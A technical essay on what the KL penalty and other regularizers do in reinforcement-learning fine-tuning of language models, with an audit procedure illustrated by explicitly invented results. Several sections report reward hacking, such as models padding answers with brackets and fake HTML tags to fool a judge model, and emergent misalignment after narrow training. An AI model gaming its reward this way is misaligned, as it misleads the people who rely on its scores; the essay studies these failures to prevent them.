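In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Their recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark from 20.5% to 29.6%. Lambert, a co-author, says they also tried a small KL penalty. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

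Lambert's explanation is that agent training tends to fail for a different reason. The policy can drift away from the one that produced its data, even while it is still close to the reference model. This happens because a task may take an agent more than 20 turns, and the training software often updates the model while older attempts are still running. The program that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the one that trains the model. In the Tmax runs, this instability was absent below five turns and grew beyond ten.

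Ivison and colleagues limit the drift by ignoring any token whose probability differs too much between the two programs. PPO's clipping uses the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be misleading. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.3% has a ratio of 3, far outside the usual clipping range, though the absolute change is tiny. A token that goes from 90% to 75% has a ratio of 0.83, which is inside the range. The Tmax method uses the difference instead, which is 0.2 percentage points for the first token and 15 for the second.

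This replaces only the stabilizing function of a dual-role term. It keeps the policy close to its recent versions, so, like other step limits, it doesn't bound how far the finished model can be from the reference model. If the old penalty also preserved refusals or a readable style, the new recipe no longer does so.

### The case for dropping it

On mathematics, the KL penalty often makes little difference to accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO at β = 0.001 and again with no penalty. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. When they added a reward that tends to shorten answers, dropping the penalty made answers 7% shorter and lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. Differences this small could be chance, but it is plausible that each run without the penalty moved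 a little further toward what its reward favored.

Lambert argues that the penalty matters less with verifiable rewards because they are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. That seems right for math problems with a single integer answer, but less convincing for agents. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to inspect their automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for leaking the answer. The team repaired or discarded these tasks. Without a similar inspection, a team doesn't know whether its rewards resist gaming well enough to justify dropping the penalty.

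There is also evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model fairly close to its starting point by itself. Lambert summarizes *RL's Razor* (2026), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that on-policy training, where a model learns from its own answers, tends to find solutions near the original model. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time and by another 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Rewarding correct answers can raise the probability of both methods in proportion until the model always succeeds, which would put it ln(1/0.21), or 1.6 nats, from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that all use the rarer method would move it ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

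In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted how much the trained model forgot of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole difference between the two methods. Lambert also cites a visual navigation study that tested models on directions expressed differently than in training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

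This evidence shows that reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised fine-tuning, but the drift could still be large. The link between divergence and forgetting is a correlation, and it concerns abilities on earlier tasks rather than behavior. Still, it gives teams that drop the penalty a good reason to keep logging the divergence. Lambert shows a healthy run of about a million episodes at β = 0, in which the divergence rises and then fluctuates, and says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

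### Runs that collapse without it

By contrast, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training collapsed easily without the KL penalty. They were teaching models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as which object is closest to a stool. A penalty coefficient (β) of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

At β = 0.0001, a policy that moves 100 nats from the reference model loses only 0.01 points of reward, so the KL penalty can hardly have preserved any particular behavior. It probably worked as a stabilizer, possibly because it is the only term with a gradient when every answer in a group fails in the same way. AdamW rescales gradients, so even a tiny penalty could then move the weights back toward the reference model.

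The penalty did not prevent reward hacking, either. The model sometimes skipped the required written observation and still received the reward for correct formatting. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, the model sometimes just added empty tags. If a tiny β keeps a run from failing, a team can conclude that the run needs some stabilizer, but not that the penalty protects the model's behavior.

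### Readable reasoning and refusals

DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, but this doesn't show the effect of dropping the KL penalty, because DeepSeek's published recipe included one, with β = 0.001. At that setting, a policy that moves 100 nats from the reference model loses a tenth of a point of reward, which is small if a correct answer earns a full point. The mixing therefore shows how little a penalty of this size preserves.

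R1's developers addressed the problem during training with a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the target is English and 70% of the words are English, the reasoning earns 0.7. This reward works with or without a KL penalty, and an engineer tempted to remove it for a better benchmark score can tell from its definition what would be lost.

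Some of the evidence on refusals is only correlational. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026) gave five models safety training and then fine-tuned them without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the share of weights they trained. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version, the lower its safety score, although the scores of larger models fell less.

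This doesn't prove that distance itself caused the damage. The more aggressive settings also overfit the mathematics data, and the models' helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats for a 200-token answer. Isolating the penalty's effect would require varying β alone.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose protecting the model earlier, so that its safety depends less on what the next engineer does. Their method maximizes the lowest average reward that any policy within ρ nats of the trained one could have. For small ρ, this is approximately

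$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)} .$$

A model that always scores 0.9 for safety has the same average as one that scores 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. At ρ = 0.02, the first model's average can't fall below 0.9, but the second's can fall to about 0.84. The method therefore favors models that are consistently safe. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the loss of safety in later fine-tuning. Mathematics models trained this way and then fine-tuned on code also had 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark than models first trained with GRPO.

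### General conduct after narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behavior that a model learns from a narrow task. For example, a model trained to write subtly insecure code may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question about lifestyle. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty to the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from each of four fields, with β = 0.1 or with no penalty, and then asked general questions. A judge model counted the answers that were coherent but badly misaligned:

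| Training data | 7B, no penalty | 7B, penalty | 32B, no penalty | 32B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 40.8% | 5.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 40.8% | 2.9% |

The runs in each pair were meant to differ only in the penalty, so the results are much stronger evidence than the correlation between distance and safety scores, though each figure comes from a single run. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

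The penalty probably did more than make the model learn less of everything. It did reduce what the smaller model learned about its narrow task. Harmful answers fell from 51.7% to 35.8% on medical questions and from 22.7% to 8.7% on legal questions. But the reductions across the four fields, between 31% and 62%, were much smaller than the reduction of 90% or more on general questions. Slower learning could still explain this difference if misalignment spreads to other topics only once the narrow behavior is strong.

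Kaczér and colleagues also tried a regularizer that penalizes changes in the model's internal representations. With this regularizer, an average of 18.8% of the smaller model's answers to general questions were misaligned, the same as with no regularizer. This is close to a substitution test, and it suggests that the KL penalty had an effect that an arbitrary replacement would not have. But the alternative may have been too weak, since changing its strength within the tested range made almost no difference.

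How much the penalty hindered learning depended heavily on the task. Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra exercises in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of them, depending on the difficulty. With the penalty, it did no better than before training. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%. In a reinforcement learning test on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with the penalty at β = 0.1. At β = 1, its score fell to 61.3%.

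Kaczér and colleagues prefer another defense, which mixes in ordinary safe examples chosen because deliberately misaligned models predict them badly. Adding 5% of such data reduced misaligned answers in the smaller model to 1.0% on average, compared with 1.6% for the KL penalty, and barely affected the narrow task. In the larger model, the KL penalty did better, with 2.8% misaligned answers compared with 4.5%.

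A team can also apply the penalty only where conduct matters. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods and found that a simple KL penalty on alignment data beat more sophisticated ones, while adding such data to the training mix was not enough. Chen and colleagues' Beacon similarly penalizes divergence on benign prompts to prevent needless refusals. Restricting the penalty this way leaves the model freer to change on the new task, but Azarbal and colleagues still found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

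The effect sizes in the table, like other exact numbers in this field, call for some caution because they may depend on accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

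The protection may also fade soon after the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after very little further training without the penalty. If so, the penalty fails the fading test in this setting, and an engineer who sets β to zero for a short final stage could undo much of the protection.

### Penalizing sharp gradients instead of distance

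In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement for the KL penalty. Their objective is

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\mu\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot.

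The idea is that reward hacks often sit on narrow peaks. For example, a judge model may give a wrong answer a high score when it has one odd kind of formatting and a low score without it. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5 points, but the reward model scores them 3 points apart. It then predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time, when the correct figure is at most 62%. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy in a flat region produces fewer such pairs, which reduces this source of reward-model error. Their proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with a known distance between any two. Language models don't fit that description, so the case for using the method on them rests on experiments.

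Computing the penalty takes little time. The software calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, calculates the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on instruction following and on GSM8K. For instruction following, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. For GSM8K, the reward came from either a rule that checks the answer or a small judge model that was given the correct answer.

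| | Model size | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, win rate | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

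The GSM8K rows also give some of the clearest evidence on when it is safe to drop the KL penalty. With a rule as the reward, dropping it did no harm and raised the smaller model's score by 8 points. With a judge model as the reward and no penalty, the larger model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the smaller model's runs, answers filled up with excess brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. An engineer who copies β = 0 from a mathematics recipe into one with a judge model is therefore taking a much bigger risk, even if the rest of the code is the same.

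The gradient penalty also helped where the reward was hard to exploit. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the model trained without a regularizer kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

*Reference resets*, an existing technique, periodically replace the reference model with the current policy and keep β the same. This seems to work like a penalty to the previous policy, because the permitted movement adds up over the rounds. If each round reaches its optimum, $i$ rounds produce the policy that would be optimal under a single KL penalty with coefficient β/$i$.

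Resets appear to do more than that, since Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β didn't work as well. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model standing in for true preferences. A 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty, and no fixed β closed the gap. Two of the three other models also improved, while the third did slightly worse. Within each round, the gradient spiked and then shrank after the reward had leveled off. As this happened, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets help by leading training into flatter regions. Resets also take many more gradient steps, which might explain part of the gain.

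Neither technique does everything that a fixed KL penalty does. At the exact maximum of the proxy reward, the gradient is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero too. The penalty therefore passes the optimum test, because it influences which solutions a finite run finds but leaves the policy with the highest proxy reward as the optimum, even if that policy is a hack. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favor regions that are flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates flattery by the same amount in every answer would create such a region.

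The gradient penalty also doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model, so it doesn't preserve the reference model's refusals where a reward model scores refusing and complying equally. The published comparisons measure win rates and mathematical accuracy, which would look the same even if refusals had disappeared. A team that switches to the gradient penalty needs to test refusals separately or reward them directly.

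## Auditing a training recipe term by term

A team can find out what a term does to a model's behavior before anyone changes or removes it. The audit has six steps, all illustrated with the same invented recipe and invented results.

The recipe trains a chat model with GRPO on math problems, everyday questions and harmful requests. It has a KL penalty to the reference model with β = 0.01, clipping at 0.2, an entropy bonus of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1. It also has a length penalty, a reward for reasoning in the user's language, a 1% cap on harmful answers and a stopping rule.

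These numbers fall within the typical ranges listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which are 0.01 to 0.2 for β and 0.1 to 0.3 for clipping. But different values of β within that range can produce very different models. By the formula for the optimal policy, a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 150 at β = 0.2 and by more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

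### Step 1: List every term

A configuration file often contains only the settings someone chose to change, so the list of terms has to include the training library's defaults. In verl's *Config Explanation*, the KL loss has a default coefficient of 0.001, but the separate switch that enables the loss is off by default. An engineer who sets the coefficient to 0.01 and overlooks the switch may train with no KL penalty.

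Defaults also change between versions. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for version 0.14 of the TRL library, gives a default β of 0.04. The default is now zero, so anyone who had never set β lost the penalty by upgrading. verl's default entropy bonus is 0.001 in an older edition of its *Config Explanation* but has been zero since version 0.3. The bonus of 0.001 in the invented recipe is this old default, which someone copied with the rest of a configuration file.

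Some settings matter even though few people would call them regularizers. Hugging Face's library limits answers to 256 tokens by default, and answers that reach the limit still count in the loss. An answer cut off before its conclusion will usually earn a low reward, so the limit acts as a second length penalty. Another option, off by default, updates the reference model every 512 steps to a blend of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. After three updates, the original model makes up only 6.4% of the blend, so the KL penalty does little to preserve its behavior, even though β is still 0.01.

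The safest source for the list is the full set of values the software logs when a run starts, together with the library's version number.

### Step 2: Classify each term and write down the reason

The team applies the paper-based tests and asks whoever wrote the recipe why each value is there. One line per term is enough if it gives a reason a newcomer could dispute.

| Term | First classification | Reason |
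|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | Stabilizer, doubtful | Added after an early run collapsed, but may preserve other habits |
| Clipping at 0.2 | Stabilizer | Limits single updates |
| Entropy bonus, 0.001 | Dual-role, doubtful | Nobody chose the value, and it may spread out unsafe answers |
| Weight decay, 0.1 | Stabilizer | Shrinks the weights by 0.02% over 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 |
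| Length penalty | Value-laden | Trades completeness for cost and reading time |
| Language-consistency reward | Value-laden | People want to follow the reasoning |
| Cap on harmful answers, 1% | Value-laden | Sets how much harm is acceptable |
| Stopping rule: highest validation reward | Stabilizer, doubtful | Avoids late instability, but ignores behavior that the reward misses |

Clipping can stay in the stabilizer class, but the team should check how varied the responses are whenever it changes the limits. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* tested 15 combinations of upper and lower limits on grade-school mathematics. It found that the limits control entropy continuously, and that entropy correlated with how many problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. In *MOER* (2026), an upper limit of 0.2 led to entropy collapse and less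 varied responses, while 0.24 worked best.

The length penalty is easy to misclassify because engineers often add it to save compute, but it can also determine how long a model reasons or how much it tells a user. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an experimental variant, Speciale, whose developers reduced the length penalty to explore longer reasoning.

### Step 3: Train with and without each doubtful term

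The team can audit the stopping rule without new training by running its behavior tests on checkpoints it has already saved. Auditing the KL penalty and the entropy bonus requires new runs. Because these two terms can offset each other, the team trains four versions: the full recipe, one without the bonus, one without the penalty, and one with neither.

In the invented audit, runs without the KL penalty sometimes collapse, so the team limits update size more strictly in both versions that lack the penalty. This keeps them stable without tying them to the reference model.

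The team compares checkpoints with the same average proxy reward, calculated without the penalty or the bonus. A run without a KL penalty usually gains reward faster, so at step 1,000 it would differ from the full recipe partly because it had learned more. Comparing the runs at the same step would make the penalty look more protective than it is. The team should also compare the final checkpoints, since users will get one of those.

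Runs that end too soon can also mislead. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) includes models trained to increase measures of their own certainty, with and without a KL penalty of 0.005. The penalty delayed their collapse but didn't prevent it, so a shorter comparison could have suggested that the penalty solved the problem.

If full runs take too much compute, the team can branch from one checkpoint. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) does this at step 600, continuing one branch with the old clipping method and the other with a new one. The branches share a history, so earlier events can't explain a later difference between them. But the team can't use branching to learn what a term did before the branch.

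#### What to measure

The score is the least informative result here, because the team has deliberately matched it. The tests should cover:

- refusals of harmful requests, including reworded ones
- needless refusals, for example of a question about how to kill a computer process
- sycophancy, by asking the same factual question with and without a false claim from the user
- diversity, by sampling several answers to the same open question
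- readability, including whether the reasoning stays in the user's language
- tasks that were absent from training

Latif and colleagues found that rewording harmful requests in the most effective of 20 styles raised a small Qwen model's compliance rate from 13.1% to 91.5%. They had no adequate test for needless refusals, so we can't tell from their experiment with anchored weight decay whether the safer model also refused more harmless requests.

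The team should report the share of prompts that got a final answer. On one benchmark, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of harmful prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, but Latif and colleagues point out that a missing answer is not a refusal.

The results should also include answer length, even when the scores are designed to correct for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a model's "length-controlled" win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on whether it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

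A result for one base model may not hold for another. When Shah and colleagues compared two ways of applying the KL penalty, the better one improved Qwen's scores mostly outside mathematics, the training subject. With Llama, the gain was 16% on mathematics and only 4% on science questions.

#### How many responses?

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the unsafe rates of two versions. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each version needs about

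$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent responses. For 10% and 12%, this is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 responses. Telling 10% from 15% takes only about 700, but telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700.

Responses to the same prompt aren't independent. If each prompt gets $m$ responses and the correlation between them is $r$, the required number of responses grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With eight responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 3,800 responses to about 17,000.

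Giving both versions the same prompts can recover much of this loss, because hard prompts then raise both rates. Latif and colleagues compared models with and without the anchor using responses to only 200 prompts, yet the 95% interval for the difference is almost exactly as wide as 1,600 independent responses per model would give. A team can't count on recovering this much, though, because a term may change the answers to some prompts a lot and to others not at all. Even with 1,600 independent responses per model, a team would detect a change from 10% to 12% only 44% of the time.

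Testing a model with one deterministic response per prompt is unreliable. Latif and colleagues ran this kind of test twice with the same recorded settings, and their GRPO model scored 3 points less safe than the original in one test and 5.5 points safer in the other.

The team must also train each version several times, because extra responses can't show how much the results vary between random seeds. Suppose the unsafe rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. The team then needs about six seeds per version to detect a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time, however many responses each model gives. For a difference of 5 points, three seeds are enough.

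Testing many behaviors also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. The team can name its most important comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold. A threshold of 0.25% for each comparison would keep the overall risk near 5%, but it would raise the sample size needed to distinguish a 10% rate from a 12% rate to about 7,300.

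#### How two conclusions change

The invented team trains three seeds per version, which makes 12 runs, and samples 4,000 responses per model to new and difficult harmful requests. It gets these averages:

| | Full recipe | No entropy bonus | No KL penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 10% | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Unsafe answers that the output filter misses | 12% | 10% | 41% | 14% |
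| Needless refusals | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Accepts a user's false claim | 14% | 14% | 23% | 22% |
| Coding problems solved | 31% | 31% | 32% | 31% |

The unsafe rates are far above 1% because the cap limits average harm on the training prompts, and these requests are new and harder.

The team had tentatively called the KL penalty a stabilizer. When the stricter step limit replaced it, training stayed smooth, but unsafe answers and sycophancy rose. So the penalty is a dual-role term that both stabilizes training and limits these behaviors. A team that looked only at reward and coding would have removed it without noticing that they had increased.

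The entropy bonus moves the other way, from dual-role to stabilizer, but only while the KL penalty is in place. With the penalty, removing the bonus makes no clear difference. Without the penalty, the bonus makes unsafe answers more varied, and the share that the filter misses rises from 14% to 41%. The team therefore records the bonus as a stabilizer "while β is at least 0.01", the only positive value it tested.

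With three seeds and a spread of 1 point between them, a result of "no clear difference" in the unsafe rate still leaves the effect uncertain by about 2 points either way. If an increase of 1 point would be unacceptable, the team needs more runs before treating the bonus as harmless.

### Step 4: Give each hidden value its own term

The KL penalty was preserving refusals and resistance to false claims, although nobody had written either goal into the recipe. The team now adds the difficult harmful requests to the prompts covered by the 1% cap, and keeps a separate set for testing. It also adds a cap on accepting false claims and another on needless refusals. Each cap gets a threshold and a named owner who has to justify that number.

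This requires a decision because removing the KL penalty halved needless refusals, which many users would welcome. With one coefficient, the team could reduce needless refusals only by accepting more unsafe answers and more sycophancy. Separate caps let the team aim for fewer needless refusals without automatically accepting more of the other two, though training may not be able to meet every cap at once.

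To check that the values have moved into the new caps, the team retrains with the caps in place and β halved. If unsafe answers and sycophancy stay within their limits, engineers have more freedom to tune β for stability.

The team then has to repeat all the behavior tests, including those for behaviors it did not mean to change. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias in a reward redirects optimization toward others. Even the corrected bias can persist. In 11 of 12 settings with an explicit length penalty, outputs became shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward implied by the trained policy.

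The KL penalty can also vary by type of prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which combines reasoning, agent and human-alignment training in one stage, reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics sometimes did better with a weak penalty or none. The invented team could likewise set β to zero on mathematics and keep it at 0.01 on conversations, much as others have anchored a model only on benign prompts.

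Some KL penalty on conversations may still be worth keeping after the new caps work, because a cap can protect only behavior that someone thought to measure. The penalty also preserves other habits, both good and bad.

### Step 5: Decide who may change what

The purpose of this step is to let engineers change real stabilizers quickly while making it hard to alter a value by accident. For the invented recipe, the rules might be:

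| Change | Who may approve it | Tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Any training engineer | Stability and reward |
| Clipping | Any training engineer | Stability and diversity |
| Entropy bonus, with β at 0.01 or more | Any training engineer | Stability and diversity |
| β | Training lead and the owners of the caps | All behavior tests |
| Length penalty | Product lead | Completeness, including safety advice |
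| Language-consistency reward | Product lead | Readability |
| Any cap | The cap's owner | All behavior tests |
| Stopping rule | Training lead and the owners of the caps | All behavior tests on the old and new checkpoints |

Some changes alter a term without changing its coefficient. Rescaling the rewards or switching the reference model, for example, should trigger the same tests as a change to β. A library upgrade can change a default or remove a term, so it should trigger a comparison of the complete list of settings from Step 1. Shah and colleagues note that one training library, Prime-RL, seems to have dropped its KL loss term.

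If every small change required a full test, people would soon avoid the process. A quick test with 700 responses could catch a rise in unsafe answers from 10% to 15%, and the team could save the larger test for release candidates. The team should also keep some prompts unused until that larger test, because repeated checks on the same prompts let it choose settings that happen to suit them. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they checked earlier exploratory runs on the same 200 prompts they used for their main result.

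### Step 6: Watch for signs of confusion

The clearest warning is a KL curve that stays flat while the rate of unsafe answers rises. The curve covers only training prompts, so the hypothetical team should then measure the divergence on prompts like those users send, and read the unsafe answers. Raising β might not help, because the KL penalty is also computed only on training prompts.

A small divergence can reassure people more than it should. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes training a vision-language model with the KL penalty switched off, and takes a measured divergence below 0.3 as confirmation that there was no "catastrophic drift." That may be a sensible check on a model trained mostly for perception tasks, but it would be weak evidence for a chat model. If the figure were in nats per answer and the reference model gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, the policy could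 still give them about 16% of the time.

Teams that train without the penalty may have no divergence curve to watch. When β is zero, Hugging Face's trainer saves memory by not loading the reference model, which is needed to measure divergence. These teams can still compare saved checkpoints with the starting model afterward.

The multiplier on the harm cap is also worth watching. If it falls to zero while unsafe answers to new requests increase, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the cost model only on familiar prompts. If it keeps rising while measured harm stays at 1%, the reward gives the policy a growing incentive to exceed the cap, and a small error in the cost model could do more damage than before.

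Written explanations of a recipe can reveal confusion about a term's role before it shows up in the training curves. "Lowered β to speed up training" is a reason to run the behavior tests, because it treats a dual-role term as only a stabilizer. "Kept the KL penalty, so refusals are safe" is also a reason to run them.

### What published recipes disclose

Several open recipes from 2026 publish enough to complete much of Step 1. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), on training agents through interaction, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), on data for training agents, both include tables of settings:

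| | Invented recipe | *OpenClaw-RL* | *OpenThoughts-Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to the reference model | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| Clipping, lower and upper limits | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.28 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.001 | 0 | None |
| Weight decay on the policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

*OpenClaw-RL* also names the formula used to estimate the KL penalty, which matters because some formulas give the wrong gradient. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* likewise states that its KL and entropy coefficients are zero. Reporting zeros is useful because when a table omits a term, readers can't tell whether the developers rejected it, forgot it or relied on a default.

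Reports on larger models can be less exact about numbers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the KL coefficient and the clipping range when it sets out its training objective, but doesn't give their values there. It also mentions a length penalty and a language-consistency reward without their weights. An outsider learns that the KL penalty was sometimes weak or absent for mathematics, but not how strong it was in the human-alignment part of training, where an auditor would most want to know.

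The same report does explain what several stabilizers are for, and one explanation is a good argument for Step 3. Sampling that excludes very unlikely tokens creates a mismatch with training, so the developers applied the same exclusions during training. They did this to fix instability, but found that excluding the tokens in both places also preserved language consistency. An engineer who removed only the language-consistency reward from such a recipe might see no change and conclude that nothing was needed to keep the reasoning in one language.

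Even a published value can be hard to trace. To reproduce Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO, Hugging Face takes the clipping limits from the paper but cites a GitHub comment for the KL coefficient of zero. Someone with only the paper might never find out where that setting came from.

The most open releases let outsiders do much of the audit. With *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the model weights, training data, code, recipes, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) continues this approach, so Latif and colleagues could measure unsafe rates at each stage of training. Saved checkpoints are enough to study a stopping rule. Removing a term still requires retraining, which anyone with the compute can do using the published code and data.

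The tables in *OpenClaw-RL* and *OpenThoughts-Agent* list values but not why the developers chose them or how behavior changed without them. Two more columns, one for the reason and one for the results of any removal test, would help the next team that copies the settings. In the invented recipe, the team would not have had to guess what the entropy bonus was for if verl's old default had come with a note.
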